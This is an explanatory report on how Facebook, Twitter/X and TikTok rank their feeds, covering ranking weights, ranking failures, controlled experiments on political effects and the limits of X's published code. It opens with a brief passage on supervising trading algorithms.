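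EU firms must also run automated surveillance for signs of market manipulation. This surveillance could catch an algorithm that places misleading orders, but here each algorithm only buys a modest number of shares that it predicts will rise. A's firm also could not look for unexpected correlations between models, as Two Sigma could, because it cannot see B's forecasts.

A regulator that could see both firms' orders would still need to know how much they would have bought if they were competing. Researchers can calculate this in a simulation because they know the share's true value. Nobody knows that value in a real market, where small orders may just mean that the firms are unsure of their information. *Algorithmic collusion* notes that firms might also escape liability for collusion that their software learned by itself, and that opaque models make such cases harder to deal with.

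A firm can still test its algorithm by running several copies against each other in a simulated market, comparing their profits with the competitive level, and forcing one copy to place larger orders. This would show whether the algorithm tends to hold back when trading against others like it, but not how it behaves against rivals whose software the firm has never seen.

Limits reliably restrict how much one firm can lose before someone intervenes. With a £5 million position limit, a 5% fall costs at most £250,000. But a strategy can stay within that limit while losing a little every day, breaking the law with small orders or making the same mistakes as competitors' strategies.

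## Facebook's feed: a new objective and a ranking failure

A trading firm can cap the size of its positions in pounds and have software enforce the limit. Facebook has no equivalent for its feed. The company, now called Meta, steers the feed largely by choosing which user actions count as success. In January 2018 it adopted a new objective, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which favoured posts that people would comment on and share. Facebook's researchers later found that MSI also favoured angry and divisive posts.

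Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. Staff wrote them for each other at the time of the events, so they are probably more candid than press statements. But they are only a selection of Facebook's internal documents, and journalists quoted only parts of them.

### How Facebook set the weights

Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the new objective as better for users' well-being and predicted that they would spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, also describes a commercial motive. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. A data scientist wrote in a 2020 memo that the teams that studied the decline "never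 really figured out why" it happened, though they suspected that professionally made video was part of the problem.

The company put together the first version of MSI in just over a month. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, CNN's Rachel Metz quotes a December 2017 note in which staff asked how, in that time, they could use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful, and learned that people cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Staff also used experiments, in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, to predict how many more original posts people would write. The weights therefore reflected both what users said they valued and what led them to post more.

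On the final scale for early 2018, a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. To be significant, a comment needed at least five different words or similar units. Metz reports 15 points for accepting an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

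These points measure interactions that have already happened, but a feed has to rank posts in advance, using predictions of what each user will do. The company's own account, *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), doesn't give the formula for combining those predictions. The simplest formula that fits the reporting multiplies each probability by its points and adds the results, as in the first section's example. The probabilities below are invented, and both posts come from friends, with a closeness multiplier of 1.

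| Predicted action | Points | Dog photo | Immigration post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| **Score with these points** | | **0.80** | **1.70** |
| **Score if every action earned 1 point** | | **0.35** | **0.18** |

The reader is six times as likely to like the photo, but the immigration post ranks first. Comments supply 1.20 of its 1.70 points, so it would stay ahead even if emoji reactions added no points. If the immigration post came from a stranger, however, the closeness multiplier would reduce its score to 0.51, below the photo's.

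Another part of the objective, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the system predicted that people would comment on or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. A quarrelsome post could therefore rise in someone's feed because the system predicted that their friends, and friends of those friends, would respond to it.

### What happened after the change

MSI did what Facebook wanted for its business. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using the site each day. Time spent fell according to Hagey and Horwitz but rose according to a 2019 note that Metz quotes. The effects also varied by country. By April 2018 Facebook had found that MSI was reducing daily use among Android users in India, and by the end of September the company had identified 11 countries for a mix of MSI and recommended video.

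In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said that the quality of their feeds had declined. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a list of things "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals had trouble reaching an audience.

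A Facebook researcher checked the complaint in November 2018 and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same was true for 13 other popular publishers and domains. In April 2019 two researchers reported that European political parties were writing more negative posts because of the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80%.

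Each of these findings has weaknesses. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the algorithm, and politicians may want an excuse for attacking their opponents. The link between negative comments and clicks is a correlation. In Spain, insults and threats on public political pages rose 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in 2017, but the conflict itself could explain the increase. Still, publishers and parties in several countries told Facebook much the same thing, and its data scientists thought the evidence was good enough to propose changes.

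### Corrections that Facebook adopted and refused

The Washington Post investigation *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces how the emoji weights changed. Hagey and Horwitz cover the dispute over downstream MSI.

| Date | Proposed correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cut all emoji reactions from 5 points to 4 | Adopted |
| April 2019 | Demote posts that attract unusually many angry reactions | Adopted, with unknown effect |
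| Second half of 2019 | Give "angry", "wow" and "haha" fewer points than "love" and "sad" | Dropped at the last minute |
| Spring 2020 | Stop using downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Adopted |
| April 2020 | Extend that change to other posts | Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of MSI |
| September 2020 | Cut "angry" to zero | Adopted |

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. This is better evidence than the complaints, because Facebook changed the weight and measured the result. But it made other changes at about the same time, such as raising "love" and "sad" to 2 points and no longer counting single-character comments, so the cut may not explain all of the improvement.

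Unsurprisingly, the change did Facebook little harm. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at 5 points each, angry reactions would have contributed only about 3% as many points as likes. They mattered because they were concentrated on certain posts, including political and health misinformation.

### What Facebook failed to foresee, and what it chose

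Before the launch, Facebook tested three strengths of MSI on a subset of users, but these tests probably could not have revealed how publishers and political parties would respond. A Polish party had no reason to rewrite its posts when only a small share of its readers had the new feed, but it did once every reader had it. A former employee, James Barnes, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire. But one employee had suggested that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that it was possible.

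By April 2019, however, Facebook had Peretti's complaint, the research on negative comments and the parties' accounts, so it knowingly kept whatever it left unchanged after that. Its data scientists had identified particular weights to change without needing to understand the neural networks. The obstacle was disagreement about what the feed was for. Zuckerberg was willing to test a wider limit on downstream MSI, but not to launch it if it materially reduced engagement.

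There were better reasons for some of the resistance. Employees pointed out that anger is a basic human emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on posts that provoke it. Giving "angry" fewer points than "love" meant deciding which emotions people should see more of, which managers were reluctant to do.

The company's spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the researchers had made the narrower claim that MSI rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing that claim when he said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook has an "integrity" team to find and reduce the damage.

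That team's main tool, demoting a suspect post by halving its score, also had a flaw. Halving was enough for an average post, which scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no maximum and that a few posts reached a billion. Half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. The demotion worked only if the model's output was reasonable to begin with, whereas a trading firm's cap on order size works whatever the model outputs. If Facebook had first capped scores at 1,000, halving would have left the same post with 500, low enough for ordinary posts to compete with it.

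### The ranking failure of 2021–22

In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. Instead of demoting posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods, the system distributed them more widely. Their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide, according to an internal report obtained by The Verge (*A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content*, 2022). The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

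The flaw had entered the system in 2019 but had no noticeable effect at first. Joe Osborne, a Meta spokesman, said the company had detected "inconsistencies in downranking" on five occasions and traced them to a software bug. He said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on the company's metrics and did not affect the deletion of posts that broke its rules. Meta did not explain in its statement what the bug was or why it had no noticeable effect for about two years.

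If Osborne's explanation is right, the prediction models' opacity did not directly cause the failure. Knight Capital's Power Peg had also sat harmlessly on a server for years until another change activated it. But Knight's fault cost it about $10 million a minute, whereas Facebook's feed seemed to work normally for most people, so Facebook's engineers had less reason to shut anything down.

Meta and The Verge disagree about how serious the failure was. The internal report called it a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all feed views to potential "integrity risks". Osborne said The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug (Arab News, *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook*, 2022) and that it affected very few views because most posts are not eligible for demotion. Carpenter's *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage* (2022) points out that Osborne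 gave no data to support this.

The two accounts may be compatible. For example, if repeat offenders normally received 1% of all views, a 30% rise would raise their share to 1.3%. "Half of all feed views" probably means views that the fault could have affected, since nobody has claimed that half the posts people saw were harmful. Outsiders cannot work out how many more people saw false posts without knowing the offenders' normal share.

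The 30% figure may also help explain why the fault was hard to find. If demotion normally halves a post's views, a post that escapes it gets twice as many views as it should. An average rise of 30% would then mean that demotion was failing on about three posts in ten, so engineers who tested a few posts might well have found nothing wrong.

### Supervising the feed through engagement alerts

Krishna Gade, a former manager at Facebook, has said that engineers supervised the feed through alerts on engagement metrics and tried to diagnose the cause when a metric moved unexpectedly. They probably could not have reviewed individual rankings instead, since Lada and colleagues put the number of candidate posts across all users in the trillions.

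These alerts are good at finding sudden faults that reduce activity. If comments normally vary by 1% from one Tuesday to the next and a broken model cuts them by 8%, engineers will know within a day. They can check what changed just before the drop and restore the earlier version.

The alerts are much worse at finding faults that increase engagement. MSI raised the number of comments, so an alert for falling comments would not have gone off while parties were making their posts more negative. Alerts based on totals can also miss faults in a small part of the feed. If repeat offenders had 1% of views, the 2021 failure would have changed overall views by at most 0.3%. Engineers seem to have noticed it because they could see misinformation rising, which requires measuring misinformation separately.

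After an alert, staff also have to diagnose the problem, which took about five months in 2021. Facebook did have explanation tools. Sethuraman (2019) announced one in *Why Am I Seeing This?* that lets users tap on a post for context about why it is in their feed. Staff once had a more technical tool for understanding a given post's ranking, but *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists an internal post by an employee regretting its loss. It isn't clear when Facebook withdrew the tool or whether it would have helped in 2021.

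Facebook could have checked the demotions directly, without explaining any predictions. If a demotion should halve scores, software can sample flagged posts every hour and compare their scores before and after the demotion. A post that scored 400 before should score 200 after, whatever the models predicted.

A comparison group can also help a company detect a ranking failure. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook once turned off safety measures for some users to see whether the measures worked. Those users saw more misinformation and shocking content, which is a serious ethical objection to the method. But if demotions then failed for everyone, the two groups would start seeing similar amounts, and the company would know that something had broken.

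### Experiments during the 2020 US election

Meta gave academics unusual access to its feeds for a set of experiments around the 2020 presidential election. In the best known, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed a randomly chosen group of consenting users the newest posts first, instead of the ranked feed, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They compared this group with participants who kept the ranked feed. The study included about 23,000 people on Facebook and a separate group on Instagram.

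Facebook participants with the newest-first feed spent about a fifth less time on the site. The figures below come from the research team's press release on Scimex, *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*. The last column is calculated from the release's percentage changes.

| Share of the Facebook feed | Ranked | Change | Newest first |
|---|---|---|---|
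| Political content | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |

Ranking made the content in the feed less civil but more trustworthy. After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, political polarisation or other key attitudes.

Related experiments also changed what people saw without measurably changing their politics. Removing reshares, which MSI had rewarded, cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and political news by more than half. It also reduced participants' knowledge of the news, because trustworthy sources were even more common among the reshares than untrustworthy ones. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026) reports that cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable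 effect on attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content.

These are strong results about changing one person's feed for a few months, but they don't test the effect that the Polish party described. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter's (now X's) feed, points out that Guess and colleagues' experiment could not capture how ranking changes the posts people write. Participants with the newest-first feed still read posts by publishers and politicians who were writing for everyone else's ranked feed. The social scientist Solomon Messing adds that Facebook's recommendations of friends, pages and groups may also divide people politically, and reordering posts does not undo those connections.

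### Emergency changes during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) questioned the comparison in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranked feed to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues' paper did not report these changes. The ranked feed in the study may therefore have been unusually good at suppressing misinformation.

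Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on links to more than a thousand news sources and estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy content fell by about 24% after the changes. They acknowledge that their definition of untrustworthy content differs from the experiment's, that the periods only partly overlap, and that a surge in election misinformation might have inflated their estimate of the drop.

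The changes could have affected 51 of the experiment's 91 days, starting on 3 November. As a rough calculation, if they cut the ranked feed's untrustworthy share by 24% on those days and left the newest-first feed unchanged, the ranked feed would have averaged about 3.0% without them, instead of 2.6%. The newest-first feed, at 4.4%, would still have contained 46% more untrustworthy content than the ranked feed, rather than the 69% the study reported. The criticism therefore affects the size of the result more than its direction, though the two datasets measure different things.

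Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that the ranking changed during the experiment and that readers needed to know this. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two of the project's academics, goes further, arguing that Meta's control over data collection raises doubts about the whole collaboration. In the project's defence, the academics had the final say over what they wrote, and Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. But Meta also paid the main research costs, and the academics saw platform-wide data only in aggregated form.

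The same estimate is evidence that Facebook could control its feed when it wanted to. Within weeks, it seems to have reduced the share of news that was untrustworthy by about a quarter. It later reversed the measures, and some employees attribute the reversal to concern about growth. The exact effects and timing of most of the 63 changes are still not public, so outsiders cannot tell which ones worked.

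### What Meta publishes about the feed

According to Meta's public page about the Facebook feed, updated on 24 June 2026, users can hide posts, unfollow or temporarily mute accounts, choose favourites, or switch to a feed with the newest posts first. Pressing "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily raises or lowers the score of a post and others like it.

The page does not include the weights, the scoring formula, the size of demotions or any error rates, so a reader cannot tell whether a comment is now worth 30 likes or one, or how far "Show less" lowers a score. The page also does not cover advertisements, and Meta describes suggested posts on a separate page, *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, so a reader would have to combine several descriptions to account for everything in one person's feed.

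Facebook has often defended this secrecy by saying details would help people manipulate the feed. The concern is reasonable, but Peretti and the Polish party worked out what MSI rewarded from how their own posts performed, without seeing the weights. Publishing how often demotions fail would help manipulators less than publishing the weights, and would have shown outsiders in October 2021 that something was wrong.

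## X's feed: measured effects and published code

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its feed, while Meta keeps the Facebook feed's weights secret. Before the code release, Twitter published results from one of the largest experiments run on a feed. The experiment showed that the feed boosted some political parties' tweets more than others', and the company's researchers could not explain why.

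### Twitter's chronological control group

When Twitter began ranking its main feed with machine learning in 2016, it excluded a random 1% of users, who continued to see posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked for Twitter, compared this group with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed. The chronological group contained about 11.6 million users and the ranked group about 46.5 million, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*, though only about 2 million of the chronological group were active on a typical day.

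The researchers measured how much ranking increased the reach of a set of tweets:

amplification = (share of ranked users reached / share of chronological users reached − 1) × 100%

A tweet counted as reaching a user if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. If a party's tweets reached 3% of users with chronological feeds and 6% of users with ranked feeds, their amplification was 100%.

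Huszár and colleagues applied this to 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties. In six of the countries, it helped the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the UK it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany showed no significant difference.

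Ranking favoured the Conservatives both in the UK, where they were in power, and in Canada, where they were in opposition, so it did not simply favour governments. It also generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones. It gave strongly right-leaning US news outlets a slight advantage over left-leaning ones, but the size of the gap depended on which organisation's political bias ratings were used.

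The party results have a complication. When the researchers looked at politicians one at a time, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both findings can be true because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians that user sees. Here is an invented example with two parties of two politicians each, and equal numbers of chronological and ranked users:

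| | Reach of each politician | Users who saw both | Party's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A, chronological | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Party A, ranked | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Party B, chronological | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Party B, ranked | 200 | 100 | 300 |

In a hypothetical example, parties A and B have two politicians each, and all four politicians have an amplification of 100%. Party A's amplification is also 100%, but party B's is 200% because ranking shows its two politicians to different people. If something like this happened on Twitter, an engineer who looked for a boost to individual right-wing politicians would not have found one.

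### An effect without a known cause

Huszár and colleagues suggested that parties may use Twitter in different ways, but left the cause to later research. In its announcement of the study, Twitter said that explaining the pattern was "significantly more difficult" than finding it, because it came from interactions between people and the system. Right-wing politicians might have written tweets that drew more replies, or their supporters might have been more active.

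Twitter also argued that amplification is a problem if it comes from how the algorithm is built rather than from how people interact with it. These causes are hard to separate in a learned system. If a model promotes tweets that attract replies, and one party's tweets attract more replies, the gap in amplification is due both to users' behaviour and to the company's decision to reward replies.

Twitter could have tested this explanation without looking inside its models. For example, it could have reduced the weight its ranking gave to replies for a random 1% of users and checked whether the gap between parties narrowed. The paper does not report such a test.

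The comparison was also imperfect. Users with chronological feeds still saw tweets that users with ranked feeds had discovered and passed on, so the study probably understated the effects of ranking. And Twitter had been using differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the system under study kept changing.

A later study examined the content of tweets rather than their authors' parties. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), it collected both the ranked and the chronological feeds of the same users. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that the tweets chosen by ranking expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed, or 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. This does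 not contradict Twitter's finding about extreme parties, because a politician from a moderate party can write a very partisan tweet.

### Switching the ranked feed on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the feed changed users' political views, which neither of the studies above did. They did not need X's cooperation, because X lets users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active US users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The surveys before and after were completed by 4,965 people.

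About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed and the rest the ranked one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning ranking on separately from the effects of turning it off.

| Participants who | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
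| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning on feed ranking moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction. The shift across all questions on these subjects was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning ranking off had no significant effect. Neither change affected which party users supported or how much they disliked the other party.

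Switching off had no detectable effect, and a small sample cannot explain this, because that comparison involved about three times as many people. The published figures imply a change between −0.03 and 0.06 standard deviations, which rules out a reversal as large as the original shift.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persisted because the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for a few hundred participants. The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one and 3% more liberal posts. It also had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feeds.

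The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the change in views. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 people who had started on the chronological feed, and the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% in the share who followed a conservative account represents about ten people. Differences between users are another possible explanation. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these users may also have differed in personality, and so reacted differently to the same posts.

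The experiment had other limits. For most participants, it relied on their own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and about 85% said they mostly had. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. X could also have changed its ranking during the seven weeks without telling anyone.

Even so, the result is a good reason to reconsider the Facebook experiment by Guess and colleagues, who found no political effects from switching ranking off. Their participants had already spent years on a ranked feed. If ranking affects whom people follow, a chronological feed will keep showing them the accounts they found through ranking. Turning ranking off therefore may not undo its effects, just as a trading firm that presses its stop button still holds the shares it has already bought.

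Twitter's 1% control group would have been ideal for testing this, because its members had never had a ranked feed. But Huszár and colleagues measured only what those users saw, not their opinions.

The platform can also change how users feel about the other party by reordering posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent study that used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's ranked feed. Moving the posts changed how much participants disliked the other party.

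### The weights that Twitter published in 2023

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and in March 2023 the company published much of the code for its ranked feed. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, from the newsletter helloai, describes that system as a collection of separate services that different teams had built over a decade, with hundreds of hand-engineered features. These are model inputs designed by people, such as an estimate of how likely one user is to interact with another.

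Twitter also published the weights it used to combine its models' predictions into a score. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* (ernests) gives a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. helloai gives 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and about −369 for a report to moderators.

These weights multiplied predicted probabilities, so a 1% chance that a particular reader would reply added 0.135 to the tweet's score for that reader, as much as a 27% chance of a like. A 0.1% chance that the reader would report the tweet subtracted 0.369.

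The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that negative feedback had a large weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking tweets they did not want. It also warns that platforms often change such weights, and Twitter had already updated them once since the release. Musk had promised to keep the published code current, but Social Media Today reports that X did not.

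The weights applied to actions such as likes and replies, whatever the politics of the tweet. The tilt towards conservative posts that Gauthier and colleagues measured a few months later may therefore have come from the models' predictions, the way the system chose candidate posts, or both. Twitter's study had found a similar tilt in 2020, so it did not begin with Musk.

### One model in place of many features

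X's current system relies on a transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences, in this case a user's past likes, replies and other actions. X adapted the transformer from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's AI company, xAI. Musk has said that the feed has been "purely AI" since November 2025, according to Social Media Today. In the introduction to the published code, X (2026) claims to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (rules of thumb).

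The system first collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find posts from other accounts, it uses one network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and a second to do the same for each post. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. It then removes duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts.

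For each remaining post, the transformer predicts how likely the user is to take various actions. X lists 15, including liking, replying, following the author and blocking the author, while helloai counted 19 in the code itself. As in the first section's example of a feed, the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Here P is the predicted probability of an action and w is its weight. The weights are positive for actions such as likes and negative for blocks, mutes, reports and "not interested". The system then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and sorts the results. A final filter removes spam and violent posts.

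### What X published in 2026 and what it withheld

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code that recommends posts and advertisements within seven days, and to do so again every four weeks. The first release came on 20 January. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) found that this release left out the advertising code and much else. X published a larger version on 15 May, about 16 weeks after the first.

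| | 20 January | 15 May |
|---|---|---|
| Code for choosing, filtering and scoring posts | Published in part | Published in part, with more components |
| Trained parameters | Withheld | Small demonstration model only |
| Action weights | Withheld | Withheld |
| Training data and training code | Withheld | Withheld |
| Advertising code | Withheld | Code for placing adverts in the feed |

The demonstration model lets anyone run the retrieval and ranking steps on their own computer. It has only two transformer layers and is smaller than the model X uses in production. The surrounding code is also incomplete. In *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, Roberg (2026) tried to build the May release and found that it referred to more than 60 named settings, including the weights for likes and reports, in a module X had not included.

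X removed the weights for "security reasons", according to Dataconomy. Presumably it wanted to make the feed harder to manipulate, which was also Facebook's reason for secrecy. Twitter had published its weights in 2023, so X is now less open about this part of the system.

### Two posts and one missing weight

An example shows how much depends on the missing numbers. All the weights and probabilities in it are invented.

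| Action | Weight | Charity appeal | Political taunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Block the author | −50 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| **Score** | | **0.17** | **0.21** |
| **Score if a block has a weight of −80** | | **0.14** | **0.06** |

The taunt ranks first when a block has a weight of −50, and the appeal ranks first when the weight is −80. They tie at −60. Someone who has read X's code knows that the weight is negative, but not whether it is above or below −60, so they cannot tell which post the user will see first.

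Outsiders who know only which weights are positive and which are negative can be sure of the order of two posts only if one is at least as likely as the other to lead to every positive action and no more likely to lead to any negative one. With 19 actions, this will often not be the case. Here, the appeal is more likely to get likes and less likely to lead to blocks, but the taunt is more likely to get replies.

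Outsiders do not know the probabilities either, because calculating them requires the production model's trained parameters and the user's history. The demonstration model can produce probabilities, but it is much smaller and may rank the same posts differently.

The formula also leaves out a step. Scoring code quoted in skills.sh's *x algo scoring* adjusts the weighted sum and then passes it through another function, which X has not published. That function receives information about the post as well as its score, so it could treat two posts with equal scores differently. It may do nothing important, but the published code isn't enough to tell.

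### More control, or less?

Removing hand-made features probably made X's system easier to maintain. When hundreds of features feed several models, a change to one can affect the others in ways that no single team expects. X also designed the transformer so that candidate posts cannot influence each other's predictions. An engineer investigating a strange ranking can therefore rerun the model on that post alone and get the same probabilities.

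X can still control the feed in several ways without understanding the transformer. Its staff can change the weight of an action, limit how often one author appears, or filter out a category of post.

X's engineers can no longer make some fine adjustments to the feed. According to helloai, the earlier system had a hand-coded boost for recent posts. Now the model receives each post's age in one-hour steps, up to about 80 hours, and learns from users' behaviour how much age matters. If users complain about seeing two-day-old posts, an engineer can't simply increase the boost, as before. The engineer could filter out all posts older than a day, including the ones people want, or retrain the model and check whether the problem has gone. A separate penalty for age would also work, but it would be the kind of hand-made rule that X removed.

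John Thickstun, a computer scientist quoted by Dataconomy, thinks these systems' decisions are moving "out of view or understanding of even the internal engineers". He is judging from outside, and X's engineers may have unpublished tools. But his description fits a design in which one network does work that separate, named parts used to do.

After the January release, Musk wrote, "We know the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements," as quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). He presented the release as a way for the public to watch X improve the algorithm. However, people who have only the code cannot find a fault in the trained parameters or see whether X has fixed it.

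The change also makes it harder to check for favouritism. The 2023 code contained a label that recorded whether Musk had written a post. The label was in the part of the code that collected statistics, so it did not prove that his posts were boosted, but outsiders could see it and ask about it. helloai found nothing similar in the 2026 code. That is less reassuring than it would have been in 2023, because a model that learns from users' behaviour could come to favour particular authors without any code that names them. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, also doubts that publishing part of the code will settle accusations of bias, because Grok's role in the ranking is unclear.

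X still uses some hand-written rules. In August 2026 it published more code, including a system that detects coordinated spam in replies. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) describes how this system works. A language model suggests which replies are spam, and ordinary code checks the suggestions and can reject them. If a suggestion passes, the system sets the reply's ranking score to zero. It ignores replies in threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, and it exempts accounts with the grey badge that X gives to governments and officials.

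The exemption for officials is written down, so people can debate whether officials should have it. But they cannot examine the instructions that X gives the language model, because X withheld them to make the system harder to manipulate. Onyx also notes that nobody outside X can verify that the published code matches the code in use.

X users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can now download a file that shows whether X has applied any labels to their account or posts, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The file may help someone whose replies have disappeared, but it does not show why the transformer ranked an unlabelled post low.

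The experiments described above all tested versions of the feed that X has since replaced, so they do not show whether the Grok-based feed favours one side or changes anyone's views. X could find out by again comparing users of the ranked feed with a group on the chronological feed, as Twitter did. Outside researchers could repeat Gauthier and colleagues' experiment as long as X lets users choose between the two feeds, but they would struggle to find people whose choice of accounts to follow was not influenced by earlier versions of the ranked feed.

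## Outside tests of TikTok and YouTube

Gauthier and colleagues could test X's feed without the company's help because X lets users switch ranking off. TikTok's main feed, the For You page, is ranked almost entirely by software that relies heavily on signals such as how long someone watches each video. To find out how such a system responds to users, outside researchers often run automated test accounts that imitate people, and they record what the platform shows each account. Other researchers ask real users to donate their viewing records. Both methods have also been important in research on YouTube.

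### Building a test from cloned accounts

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can get rid of a topic they no longer want on TikTok's mobile app. The topics tested were cooking, fitness and sports betting.

The researchers first created matched accounts on emulated Android phones. They reset each phone's advertising ID, skipped TikTok's questions about interests and refused it access to contacts. One account searched for cooking videos and watched 25 of them. It then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching the ones about cooking and skipping the rest within two seconds. A baseline account skipped everything. The first account's feed contained 89 cooking videos (44.5%), compared with 17 (8.5%) in the baseline's.

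A language model classified videos as cooking or non-cooking using their descriptions, hashtags and similar text. It missed about a fifth of the cooking videos that human raters identified, so the true counts were probably higher.

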